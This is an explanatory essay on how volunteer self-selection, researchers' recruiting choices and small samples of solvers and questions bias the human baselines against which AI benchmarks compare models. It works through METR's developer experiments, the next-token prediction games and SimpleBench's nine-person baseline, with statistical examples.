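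Carelessness is still a problem in some groups. Uittenhove, Jeanneret and Vergauwe (2023), in *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, gave the same memory task to 255 psychology students in Geneva, 300 people from Prolific and 196 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants had to remember four letters while checking sums. The researchers looked for abnormal response times or accuracy, and for two patterns that appear when people follow the instructions. One is worse memory when people have to keep repeating "mamma mia", which stops them from rehearsing the letters.

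In the laboratory, 88% of students passed every check, compared with 73% of students tested online. The rate was 71% for Prolific participants but only 35% for Mechanical Turk workers. Pay does not explain the difference between the platforms, because both groups received about $10 for 30 to 45 minutes. The checks measure compliance more than ability, and someone who remembered the letters in an unusual way could fail them. Concerns about distraction and differences in equipment also persist, according to *A New Remote Guided Method for Supervised Web-Based Cognitive Testing*, which describes a way to supervise people online.

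Improving data quality can make a baseline less accurate. If the volunteers who solve 69% of items that half the population can solve were joined by enough careless ones to make up 27% of the sample, and those got nothing right, the overall score would be 50%, which happens to match the population's. Removing the careless answers, as most guides recommend, would raise the score to 69%, because those answers had offset the bias in who volunteered.

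Meng's formula does not cover carelessness. It assumes that the recorded values are right and deals only with whose values the researchers have.

### METR's developer experiment

Self-selection can also grow until it spoils a study design that once worked. Between February and June 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced open-source programmers faster. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust its results.

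The second experiment had 57 developers, with a median of ten years' experience. Ten had taken part in the first, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects. Each developer listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers recorded how long the work took. They submitted more than 800 tasks.

Random assignment makes the tasks where AI is allowed comparable to those where it isn't, but only among the tasks that developers submit. By late 2025 many developers relied on AI agents that write and run code, and more of them refused to join METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. One developer from the first study wanted to help but was torn because "I really like using AI". METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

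Of the developers who did join the study, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

Withholding tasks can hide the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Seven take four hours each with or without AI, and the other three take 20 hours each by hand but two with AI. All ten would take 88 hours by hand and 34 with AI, a saving of 61%. If the developer submitted only the first seven, the experiment would show no saving.

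METR estimated that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so the figures alone do not establish that AI helped. METR thinks that it probably did, and that the estimates are likely to be a lower bound on the true speed-up, because the developers and tasks that would benefit most from AI were the most likely to be missing. It also says that this selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

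Based on interviews and surveys, METR blamed the developers' higher expectations of AI more than the lower pay. That is plausible, but the experiment itself cannot separate the two causes, because the tools improved and the pay fell between the two studies. METR also found that recorded times had become less reliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR's experiment measured how AI changes working time and did not produce a benchmark baseline. METR could predict the direction of the bias because developers were avoiding work without AI. Anyone who wants a baseline for unaided programmers would probably meet the same refusals, but their effect would be harder to predict. Losing the heaviest AI users would make the baseline too low if they are also the best programmers, and too high if they are weaker or have lost practice.

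Some of the new designs METR considered would reduce one kind of selection but increase another. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would stop them from withholding individual tasks, but it would give people who dislike working without AI an even stronger reason not to take part. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more of them to join.

METR also tried a questionnaire, which does not require anyone to give up AI. In May 2026 it reported that the median respondent estimated working three times as fast with AI tools. METR gave reasons to doubt such large estimates. One was that its own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group it examined. The staff may have been remembering METR's earlier finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

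A later pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), removed both the choice of task and the need to work without AI. Every participant had eight hours to make the same training program run faster, using one of two AI models assigned at random. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because no one worked unaided, this design avoids the refusals but cannot supply a human baseline.

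### What the corrections can fix

Weighting is the most common correction. If graduates make up 60% of the volunteers but 30% of the population, each graduate's score counts half as much as it otherwise would, and non-graduates' scores count for more. This works fully only if the volunteers in each group resemble the rest of that group. On a reasoning test they may well not, because a non-graduate who spends an evening on logic puzzles is probably better at them than most non-graduates.

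Suppose, in the model, that education has a correlation of r with ability and affects volunteering only through ability. Weighting the volunteers to match the population's education removes a fraction r² of the bias. If r is 0.5, which is fairly strong, weighting removes only a quarter of the bias. The volunteers' figure falls from 69% to 64%, while the correct figure is 50%.

Weighting by age and sex can achieve even less if neither is closely related to the score. When Germine and colleagues dropped the matching by age and sex, almost all their comparisons of average scores came out the same way. The 2024 election poll was far off even though its respondents had been selected to resemble US adults. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise, because a few people's scores count heavily. Meng accepts that weighting often reduces error, but points out that correct weights depend on each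 person's chance of taking part, which researchers rarely know.

Screening tests are good at removing people who do not understand the instructions or do not try. Filtering by past approval rates is less effective. The Mechanical Turk workers in the Geneva study all had approval rates above 95% and at least 100 completed tasks, while Uittenhove and colleagues did not screen the Prolific participants.

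Screening people for ability also creates a bias. Suppose researchers draw a random sample and admit only those who solve one qualifying item that half the population can solve. Under the probit rule used above, this raises the human score on other items of the same difficulty from 50% to 67%, almost as much as the self-selection in the earlier example. The GLUE researchers' requirement of 65% on practice questions may have had some of this effect.

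It is better to keep every volunteer and measure how unusual the group is by giving them a test that already has population scores. If they average half a standard deviation above the population mean on an established reasoning test, they are probably above average on the benchmark too. But the two tests will not measure exactly the same ability, so weighting the benchmark results by scores on the established test removes only the bias that the two tests share. The population scores may also come from people who volunteered.

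Hiding the purpose of a study can make it less attractive to enthusiasts. An invitation to "a one-hour online study" should draw fewer puzzle lovers than an invitation to "beat AI at logic puzzles". But people who agree to take part in any research tend to be more educated, and hiding the purpose doesn't change that. Participants also learn what the task is when they see the first item, and those who dislike it can leave, so some of the selection happens later. Researchers also have to tell people enough for them to give informed consent, and in some studies that information puts people off. METR could hardly have recruited developers without telling them that they would have to do half their tasks without AI.

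Random invitation is the strongest of these remedies. Researchers draw names or addresses at random from a list that covers the target population, so ability no longer affects who is invited, though it can still affect who accepts. Suppose half the population would score 70% and half would score 30%, for an average of 50%. If 20% of the stronger half and 10% of the weaker half accept, participants will average 57%. If researchers raise acceptance to 80% and 70% by paying more and asking again, the average falls to 51%.

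Few people will do an hour of hard puzzles at a stranger's request, so high acceptance rates are expensive. Even when few people accept, random invitations have an advantage over an open call because the researchers know whom they asked. They can compare those who accepted with those who refused on anything the invitation list records, such as age or region. They can also offer more money to a random subset of the refusers to see whether they score differently.

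When researchers can't afford any of this, they can at least show how much the baseline depends on assumptions about self-selection. For items of similar difficulty, a volunteer score of 69% implies a population score of 69% if ability has no effect on volunteering, 58% if each standard deviation of ability raises the chance of volunteering by half, and 50% if it doubles the chance. An AI model that scores 75% beats the population under all three assumptions, while one that scores 60% does so only if the volunteers were unusually able.

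## Volunteer solver studies and their faults

Published baselines seldom come with a population score to check them against, so readers have to judge them by who took part, how the researchers recruited them and what the participants did. In one of the best-documented cases, researchers tested whether people can beat language models at predicting the next token (a word, piece of a word or punctuation mark) of a text, which is the task the models are trained on.

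Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues tested this with two online games in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022). They did most of the work at Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. They first reported the results in a forum post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, and softened some of them after peer review.

### Guessing the next token

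Sixty people played the first game, all of them staff or advisers of Redwood Research or members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality. They earned $30 an hour, so they were volunteers only in that they chose to take part. Each player started at a random point in a collection of web text, guessed the single most likely next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the token after it.

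The players' top-1 accuracy, the share of guesses they got right, was 29% over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3's was 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, scored higher than every player.

Twenty-two of the 60 players stopped before their fiftieth guess and together supplied less than 6% of the guesses. The 29% therefore describes the players who were willing to keep going. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy ranged from 26% to 32%. That is reasonable evidence that an afternoon of practice doesn't help much, but weak evidence about the effect of months of practice.

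Self-selection probably raised the human score. People who work at an AI lab know a lot about language models, and the original post describes some of them as very motivated to do well. They still lost to GPT-3 by 27 points, and typical adults would probably have lost by more. A model's win over an unusually able group supports the claim that it beats typical people, but a loss to such a group does not show that typical people would beat it too.

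One clear handicap for the players was not knowing how the models divide text into tokens. The website stopped them from entering impossible tokens, and the researchers excluded the 6.3% of questions whose answer was a character the players could not enter, such as a line break. After reviewers asked for more analysis, Roger rescored the game using only tokens that were whole words, which made up 62% of the total. The gap between people and models shrank considerably. Shlegeris and colleagues could not tell how much of the change came from removing awkward tokens, because the filter also removed many rare names, and models know far more of those than people do.

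The 29% human figure agrees with earlier work. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a neuroscience study in which the combined guesses of 50 people predicted 28% of the next words in a podcast transcript, compared with 36% for GPT-2. Because that study used different solvers and text, the 29% is less likely to be a result of who happened to play.

### The perplexity game

Top-1 accuracy considers only a predictor's favourite token. Language models train to give every possible token a probability, and the usual measure of how well they do it is perplexity:

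perplexity = 2^L, where L is the average of −log₂(probability given to the correct token).

Lower perplexity is better. A predictor that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/12 would have a perplexity of 12, as if it were choosing at random among 12 options.

A commonly cited 2020 presentation reported a perplexity of about 12 for humans and 20.5 for GPT-3, which would make humans much better at predicting text. Shlegeris and colleagues reject the human figure, mainly because it was extrapolated from sentence ratings rather than measured by having people predict text. The researchers who produced it in 2017 asked people to rate sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"). They fitted a curve relating these ratings to the perplexities of several weak language models, then extended it far beyond the best of those models to estimate the perplexity for human writing.

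The human and GPT-3 figures also came from different collections of text. Shlegeris and colleagues consider this a small problem, because GPT-2 does slightly worse on the collection used for the human figure than on the one used for GPT-3's. If GPT-3 behaves similarly, testing both on the same text would have increased the apparent human lead.

Measuring human perplexity directly is hard because nobody can state probabilities for some 50,000 tokens, so the second game asked people to compare two tokens at a time. Suppose a language had only three tokens, and a player thought the next one was "dog" with a probability of 50%, "cat" with 40% and "car" with 10%. The player should give "dog" 56% (50/90) against "cat" and 83% (50/60) against "car". These answers imply that "cat" is 0.8 times as likely as "dog" and "car" 0.2 times as likely. Since the three probabilities add up to one, the probability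 of "dog" must be 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.2), or 50%.

With a real vocabulary this would take about 50,000 comparisons for each token of text. The game therefore used only alternatives generated by the language model GPT-2 small, and gave extra weight to answers about tokens that this model rarely generates. It used only about ten alternatives per text, which tends to make the estimated perplexity too low. When the researchers tested the method on language models with known perplexity, using about 40 alternatives, it was wrong by at most half a bit. The error could be larger with ten, but it makes people look better than they are, so it does not weaken the conclusion that they are worse than the models.

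Because a language model supplied the alternatives, players could also look for the token that seemed machine-made, when the researchers wanted them to judge which token was more likely. The scoring rule was meant to remove this temptation. Let g(x) and g(y) be the probabilities that GPT-2 small gives to tokens x and y, and let p be the player's stated probability that x is correct. The score is g(x) × log p if x is correct and g(y) × log(1 − p) if y is correct.

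From the player's point of view, the chance that x is the real token and y the generated one is proportional to h(x) × g(y). Multiplying each chance by its reward gives an expected score proportional to

g(x) × g(y) × [h(x) × log p + h(y) × log(1 − p)],

which is highest when p = h(x)/(h(x) + h(y)). The language model's probabilities affect the size of the reward but not the best answer, so players do best by reporting their own relative beliefs. This holds only if they play optimally, which Shlegeris and colleagues call "a questionable assumption".

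Fifty-four people recruited from the same two sources joined this game, which paid $15 for about half an hour. Nineteen finished a set of 40 questions and 11 finished a set of 80. Their answers make up the entire reported total of 1,640 (19 × 40 + 11 × 80), so at least 24 of the 54 people contributed nothing to it. The calculation also combines answers from different people as if they all had the same beliefs about each text, which the original post calls a dubious assumption.

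People came out worse than every model in the original analysis, including a toy model with only two layers.

### What readers objected to

The most damaging objection is that the perplexity game tests people's skill with probabilities as well as their ability to predict text. Players chose from 11 values between 1% and 99%, and a single overconfident answer can greatly raise the measured perplexity. If the player in the example gave "cat" 99% against "dog", "cat" would seem 99 times as likely, and the implied probability of "dog" would be at most 1%. That token's contribution to L would rise from 1 bit to at least 6.6 bits. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that the high human perplexity is probably due in part to poor calibration, a mismatch between the probabilities people state and how often they are right.

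Some players also found the scoring confusing. One reader of the original post was 20% ahead of the best model, then lost 400 points on a single answer of 30%. The feedback that followed was about a different sentence. Roger replied that the scoring rule can produce such a loss because it heavily penalizes players for missing a token to which the language model gave a very high probability. The wrong feedback was a bug, which he thought was uncommon. The top-1 game did not require probabilities or use this rule, so its result is more convincing.

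Other readers objected to the lack of practice. The token players had a few hours at most, whereas the people whom DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat at Go had trained for years and were among the best of a large population. One reader argued that people's brains may predict words very well during ordinary reading, even if people can't report those predictions in an unfamiliar game. Another suggested having people practise for several days and measuring how much each doubling of practice time improved their scores.

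A defender of the study replied that it should be taken at face value, as a comparison of how well people and models do this task. That fairly describes what the games measured. They provide good evidence that people cannot consciously name the next token as often as a small language model can, but much weaker evidence about what happens in the brain during reading.

Oh and Linzen (2026) approach the question through reading behaviour, so participants do not have to state probabilities. As language models have become better at predicting the next word, their predictions have become less useful for explaining how people read. Oh and Linzen argue that this is because current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers do. They infer human predictive ability from reading behaviour rather than scoring it directly, but their approach avoids the objection about unfamiliar games.

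In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the predictability of English by having people guess text one character at a time. His figures correspond to a perplexity per token of between 7 and 60, which is lower than the estimate from the games. His choice of solvers, his wife Mary and the engineer Bernard Oliver, may explain the difference. According to the original post, they may have been better at the task or more practised than the players in the games, and later estimates by other researchers agree with the games' higher figure.

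After the peer review, Roger wrote that the original results had been "slightly overstated". He was no longer confident about how people compare with GPT-2 small, but was still confident that they do far worse than the smallest models in practical use for generating text. The corrections were too small to close the gap between people and larger models.

### Seven computer science students

Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a smaller and simpler human study in *LONGREASONARENA*. Their benchmark tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without losing its place. Each item gives a programming problem and an input, and the model must work out the answer a correct program would produce. The researchers run a program on each input and count the lines of code it executes. Level 1 items take 100 to 10,000 lines, and Level 3 items take 100,000 to a million.

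Ding and colleagues had seven computer science students, all volunteers, answer questions from a random set of 20 Level 1 items. The students took four minutes per question on average and got 75% right. They could search for solutions and use computational tools, but could not run code that solved the whole problem. The researchers call this a preliminary baseline and conclude that the benchmark is challenging for people with relevant knowledge as well as for models.

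That conclusion is modest and roughly what the design can support. However, readers may compare the 75% with the wrong model score. The abstract gives GPT-5's accuracy on Level 3, 27.8%, which would make people seem far ahead. The students attempted only Level 1, where GPT-5 scored 84.2%, 9 points above them. Nobody tested people on Level 3, where the typical item executes about 150 times as many lines.

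The students' speed also raises doubts about whether they traced the code step by step. The typical Level 1 item executes about 1,200 lines, so finishing one in four minutes would mean working through five lines a second. The students must often have found a shortcut or relied on a tool. The benchmark is supposed to test patient execution of many steps, so their 75% may measure a different skill than the models' scores do.

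Ding and colleagues also removed every problem for which GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 solved all five Level 3 versions. This is a good way to keep a benchmark hard, but it makes the comparison with people uneven, because nobody removed the problems that people reliably solve.

### Graduate students answering what they are good at

*Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) introduces VisReason, a benchmark of 1,505 questions about pictures in ten categories, from spotting differences to sudoku. The human baseline comes from ten graduate students at the authors' institution. The paper calls them volunteers, although each received 1,000 yuan, or about $140. They worked without search engines or AI tools and scored 71.4%. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 47.5%.

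The researchers chose students with complementary strengths and gave them questions in the areas they were good at. This can inflate the human score. Suppose one student gets 80% on sudoku and 40% on recognising places, while another gets the reverse. Each would average 60% on the whole test, but if each answers only the questions that suit them, the human score is 80%.

Matching solvers to items is reasonable when a baseline is meant to represent specialists, as it was for Sehwag and colleagues. But VisReason tests everyday visual reasoning, and its results table labels the score simply "Human Performance". A reader could easily take that to mean the score of one ordinary person who worked through the whole test.

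The published results can be used to give the models the same advantage, which partly corrects for the matching. Taking the best model in each category, instead of the best model overall, raises the models' score only from 47.5% to 48.4%. The human lead is still 23 points, so matching only the students to categories does not explain it unless their abilities were very uneven. Matching matters more in categories where the gap is small. The matched students scored 80.0% at working out where a picture was taken and 56.9% on board games, compared with 76.0% and 51.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Students without a particular interest in maps or chess might well have scored below the model in both categories.

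The paper says that people can solve VisReason "reliably". That describes the category where solvers draw a box around a target object (the students scored 81.7%) better than it describes sudoku (45.6%).

*VGenST-Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about events in videos, handled its volunteers more carefully. Its ten baseline solvers came from varied backgrounds outside computer science, because the researchers wanted to measure general reasoning rather than expertise. None had helped check the items or judge the quality of the videos. Each watched 120 videos, so the score does not depend on giving people the questions that suit them.

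### Twenty people who wanted to test themselves

The volunteers for CogSense-Bench, another test of visual reasoning, came closest to the pure enthusiasts described earlier. In *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 unpaid volunteers aged 18 to 34 through online platforms. According to the paper, they took part purely out of interest in AI evaluation and in how they would do on the benchmark. They took an average of 45 minutes to answer 100 multiple-choice questions in an online form, and scored 88.4%. GPT-5.2 scored 40.3%, and a model the researchers had trained for such questions scored 73.8%.

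The paper describes the recruitment of these people as "a random sampling strategy", but people who volunteer because a test interests them are at best a random sample of interested people. Li and colleagues do state that recruiting unpaid volunteers limits how representative the baseline is, and that they do not present it as a population estimate. Few of the studies here are this explicit. However, the disclaimer is in an appendix, while the results table near the front of the paper has a row labelled "Human".

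Under the self-selection model from the previous section, if each standard deviation of ability doubles the chance of volunteering and the items are of similar difficulty, a volunteer score of 88.4% corresponds to a population score of about 76%. People's lead over the specially trained model would then fall from 15 points to 2, while their lead over GPT-5.2 would still be about 36 points. The baseline is therefore good enough to show that GPT-5.2 was far behind people in general, but not that the trained model was.

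Changes to the items may also have raised the score. The volunteers got 97.9% in the mental simulation category, where about three-quarters of the items come from the first two versions of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that the average person solves 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles in the first version. People have to construct the answer grid in the original puzzles, but in CogSense-Bench they pick it from several options. The difference between 64.2% and 97.9% could come from the easier format, the keener solvers or both, and the study cannot separate the two.

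Li and colleagues did check for effort by looking at response times, and found that nobody had rushed. They also took the high consistency of the answers as a sign of engagement, but this is weak evidence. If two people are each right 88.4% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they will give the same correct answer on 78% of questions. The score itself is better evidence, because careless people could not have got 88.4% by guessing.

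### Players who may have played before

A public website can attract many more volunteers than a university department can, but it is harder to know who those volunteers are. In July 2025 ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI, put three games with unexplained rules online as a preview of ARC-AGI-3. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that over 1,200 people played more than 3,900 games in about a month, and that most people beat the games.

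ARC Prize measures how many actions a player needs to complete each level, and counts only the first run because later runs test memory as well as learning. Some people played a game more than once. If 1,200 people had each played all three games once, they would have played only 3,600 games, fewer than the actual total. ARC Prize also describes players who kept practising until they found the shortest possible route.

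The records came from people who had logged in, and some of them may have played anonymously beforehand. ARC Prize could remove the repeat games it knew about, but not those that followed anonymous play. It therefore decided not to use the data for standardised scoring and planned a controlled study with more than 200 participants.

A modest amount of hidden practice could have distorted the baseline. Suppose newcomers need 300 actions to finish a game and people on their second attempt need 120. If a third of the supposed first runs are really second runs, the human average falls to 240. An AI agent that takes 600 actions would then get an efficiency score of 40%, instead of the 50% it should get relative to newcomers.

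Researchers who recruit through a crowd platform can more easily control whether participants are new to a task. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), a study of how people and AI agents choose between routes, prohibited repeat participation and used identifier checks to confirm that its 480 Prolific participants were all different people. Such controls do not make a sample representative, and the paper states that its sample does not represent any population.

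### Faults that recur

Six faults appear again and again in studies like these. They do not all push the human score in the same direction.

| Fault | Example | Likely effect on the human score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation | Li and colleagues | Unknown |
| Solvers are colleagues or contacts of the researchers | Shlegeris and colleagues | Usually too high |
| Solvers get the items that suit them | *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* | Too high for any one person |
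| Solvers attempt only the easier items | Ding and colleagues | Too high for the whole benchmark |
| Some solvers have practised | ARC Prize | Too high for newcomers |
| Nobody checks that solvers are trying | Ding and colleagues | Too low if some are careless |

Without a response rate, readers can't tell how much the people who didn't take part could have changed the result. Suppose that Ding and colleagues had invited a class of ten students, and that seven had taken part, answered the same number of questions each, and averaged 75%. The class average would have been 52.5% if the other three had all scored 0%, and 82.5% if they had all scored 100%. If seven of 700 invited students had replied, the average for all 700 could have been between about 1% and almost 100%. These ranges assume extreme scores from the students who didn't take part, but the seven reported scores would be the same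 in both cases. Researchers who know how many people they invited can easily report the number.

Recruiting through contacts is common because it is quick and often free. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models describe data that change over time, invited university students through academic networks. The students answered 10 to 14 multiple-choice questions in an online form, without compensation. They were told not to use external tools, which the paper says ensures a fair comparison with the models. An online form cannot enforce that instruction, so the comparison is fair only if the students followed it.

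Researchers' contacts may try harder than strangers because they want to help, which can partly make up for the lack of pay. If a company's benchmark is meant to show that people are ahead of AI, an employee has a reason to spend an extra ten minutes on a puzzle, while an unpaid stranger has little. Both count as volunteers, and readers can't tell from an average score which kind took part.

Faults in a study can bias its scores in opposite directions, but researchers cannot assume that they cancel out. The students in the LongReasonArena study worked on the easiest items and could use tools, which would raise their score. They were also unpaid, and the paper reports only their average time, so some may have given up early, which would lower the score. Without further measurements, there is no principled way to adjust the score for each fault.

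### What volunteer studies can establish

Volunteer studies work best when they are used only to show that people can solve the items. Self-selection even helps here, because enthusiasts are more likely to find a solution if there is one.

An average score does not show whether people can solve every question, so researchers need to publish results for each item. If all seven students in the LongReasonArena study had answered all 20 questions, an average of 75% could mean that one or two students missed each question. It could also mean that everyone solved the same 15 questions and nobody solved the other five, in which case those five might have wrong answer keys. Similarly, the average of 45.6% on VisReason's sudoku puzzles does not show whether more than half of the puzzles were never solved by any participant.

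Volunteer studies can also settle comparisons when the gap is very large. On VisReason's spot-the-difference questions, the students scored 77.4% and the best model 4.8%. Even if typical adults scored half as much as the students, they would still be far ahead of the model. When a study is probably biased in people's favour, a finding that they did worse than a model is more convincing, as in the next-token games.

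When people struggle with an item, they often reveal a problem with the item itself. The next-token players could not enter line breaks, so the researchers excluded questions that no person could have answered correctly. Players of the ARC-AGI-3 preview asked for an undo button, and too many could not tell which actions were available in each game, so ARC Prize decided to add the button and show the available actions. Without those changes, some people's misunderstanding of the controls would have counted as poor reasoning in a later baseline.

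## What a few solvers and a few questions can show

Even without self-selection, a different handful of people would produce a different score. This matters most when a model comes close to the human baseline, as happened in 2026 on SimpleBench, a set of six-option multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The questions involve space, time, social sense and trick wording, and require no more than high-school knowledge.

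Philip, who runs the YouTube channel AI Explained and created SimpleBench, at first wrote that English-speaking people could score "90%+" on it while leading models got less than 50%. The benchmark's home page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, puts the measured human baseline lower, at 83.7%, "based on our small sample of nine participants". An early version of the text says that these people outperformed all 13 models tested, including OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 41.7%.

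By November 2025 the top model on the SimpleBench leaderboard was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 76.4%. Claude Fable took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter, which tracks such leaderboards. At that point the SimpleBench home page still said that people beat every tested model. By 8 September, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had passed the nine people, with 86.6% and 86.5%, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's summary of the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, at 83.6%, was a tenth of a point below the people.

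### How uncertain the 83.7% is

The nine people were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics. According to Tabbit, which draws on the benchmark's technical report, each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, and together they covered all 204. That makes about 225 answers, so nearly every question was answered by only one person. Independent random draws would have left about 30% of the questions unanswered, so the team must have assigned the questions systematically.

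The leaderboard gives no standard deviation for the nine scores. It lists a "Highest Human Score" of 95.4%, but nobody can get 95.4% on 25 questions, because 23 right is 92% and 24 right is 96%. The average of nine such scores cannot be 83.7% either, because the nearest possible values are 83.6% and 84.0%. Perhaps some people answered slightly more or fewer than 25 questions.

To calculate the uncertainty we therefore have to assume a spread, say a standard deviation of 10 points across the nine scores. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, or 10/√9 = 3.3 points. With nine people, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.31 standard errors either side of the average, rather than the 1.96 used for large samples, because nine scores give only a rough estimate of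 the spread. The interval is 83.7% ± 7.7 points, or 76% to 91%.

Claude Fable's 81.9% is well inside that range, so the claim that people outperformed it had very little support. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 86.6%, which is also inside the range, so the results from nine people cannot show that it overtook human solvers either. Even Gemini 3 Pro's 76.4% is just inside. The original claim about o1-preview was safe because the gap was 42 points.

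The assumed standard deviation of 10 points could be wrong, but not by enough to make the comparison reliable. If all nine people had been equally able, chance alone would still have given their scores on 25 questions a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, and the interval would be ±5.7. If 95.4% is the best of the nine scores, the standard deviation is probably about 8, since the best of nine people is typically 1.5 standard deviations above their average. A standard deviation of 15 would give ±11.5.

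How many people would it take to tell 81.9% from 83.7%? Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning that if a gap of the stated size exists, the study has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant one. When the model's score is treated as exact, the number of people needed is about

n = (2.8 × s/d)²,

where s is the standard deviation between people and d is the gap. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the threshold for significance, and 0.84, which puts that threshold low enough for 80% of studies to clear it. With s = 10 and d = 1.8, n is about 240. Nine people would detect a gap of 1.8 points less than one time in ten. For an 80% chance of success with nine people, the gap would have to be about 11 points.

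### Many answers from few people

Answers from the same person are related, so the precision of a human baseline depends on the number of people as well as the number of answers. If nine people each answered 200 questions, the study would have 1,800 answers, but its estimate would be less precise than one from 1,800 coin tosses. A solver who reads carelessly will do so on question after question, so another hundred answers from that solver add little information about them beyond the first hundred.

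Having few questions causes the same problem as having few solvers. If a benchmark has only nine questions and two happen to be very hard, a thousand solvers will all face the same two. The score will be precise for those nine questions but a poor guide to the skill they are supposed to represent.

When everyone answers every item, the two sources of error combine as follows:

variance of the mean = person variance/people + item variance/items + interaction variance/(people × items).

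Person variance measures how much people differ in overall ability at the task, and item variance measures how much items differ in difficulty. Interaction variance covers everything else, including lucky guesses, slips, and cases such as a sailor finding a question about tides easier than their overall ability would suggest. The standard error is the square root of the total.

Only the interaction variance is divided by the number of answers. Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from having few people, or vice versa.

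In an invented example, people get 80% of answers right, so a single answer has a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Of this, 0.01 comes from differences between people (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points), 0.03 from differences between items, and 0.12 from the interaction between people and items. Every design below collects 1,800 answers.

| Design | Error from people | Error from items | Error from interaction | Standard error |
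|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 people, 200 items | 0.00111 | 0.00015 | 0.00007 | 3.6 points |
| 30 people, 60 items | 0.00033 | 0.00050 | 0.00007 | 3.0 points |
| 200 people, 9 items | 0.00005 | 0.00333 | 0.00007 | 5.9 points |

If the 1,800 answers were independent, the standard error would be only 0.9 points. Treating the nine-person study's answers as independent would give an interval about a quarter as wide as it should be. Even if the nine people answered an unlimited number of questions, the standard error would never fall below 3.3 points. The 30-person study is as precise as about 180 independent answers.

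*StateSight* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning from images, used the middle design. Thirty adults completed the same 60-item packet with no time limit and no calculators, AI or scratch drawings. The researchers call this a convenience sample and say it tests whether people can make sense of the benchmark, not how well the population can do.

When every solver answers the same packet of questions, researchers can also tell hard questions from weak solvers. They can't do this in *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*, where each student answered only the questions that suited them. A low sudoku score there could mean that the puzzles were hard or that the students who took them were weak. SimpleBench has a milder form of this problem. If only one person attempted a question and got it wrong, researchers can't tell whether the question was hard or the person was weak.

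### Giving people and models the same items

When people and models answer the same questions, part of the error from the choice of questions cancels out in the gap between their scores. If a set happens to contain too many easy questions, both scores rise, and the gap changes less than either score does.

Testing people and a model on the same items reduces the standard error of the gap between their scores if the same items tend to be hard for both. Suppose each score comes from 60 items, with the item variance of 0.03 used above. With two separate sets of items, item variance contributes 3.2 points to the standard error of the gap. With one shared set and a correlation of 0.5 between the difficulty for people and for the model, it contributes 2.2 points. The contribution would fall to zero with a perfect correlation and stay at 3.2 points with no correlation. SimpleBench includes trick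 questions that the team chose because models get them wrong and people mostly get them right, so the correlation there may be weak.

The error from items also disappears if the claim is only about the benchmark itself, for example that a model scores higher than people on these 204 questions. The nine SimpleBench solvers covered the whole set between them, so the choice of questions adds no sampling error to that narrower claim. Error from the choice of solvers remains, so with the variances in the example, the interval would shrink only from ±7.7 to about ±7.2.

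However, models and people may no longer be answering exactly the same questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports on its *SimpleBench* page that models answer 213 questions, nine more than the 204 in the technical report. If the team added nine questions after the human study, no one in the baseline has attempted them. Nine questions are 4% of the benchmark, which is more than the gap between Claude Fable's score and the human score.

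### Fifteen right out of twenty

A small number of questions limits a study even when there is only one solver or the solvers are almost identical. If someone gets 15 out of 20 right, the standard error at 75% is √(0.75 × 0.25/20) = 9.7 points, and the obvious formula for a 95% interval gives 56% to 94%.

That formula works badly with few questions. For someone who gets 20 out of 20 it gives a standard error of zero, as if the person could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval avoids this by testing every possible true rate p and keeping those that fit the result. A rate fits if

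|0.75 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20).

A rate of 60% is plausible because at p = 0.60 the difference is 0.15, which is less than the right-hand side of 0.21. At p = 0.50, the difference of 0.25 exceeds the right-hand side of 0.22, which rules out 50% as a plausible rate. Solving for the two limits gives an interval of 53% to 89%. For 20 out of 20, the same method gives 84% to 100%.

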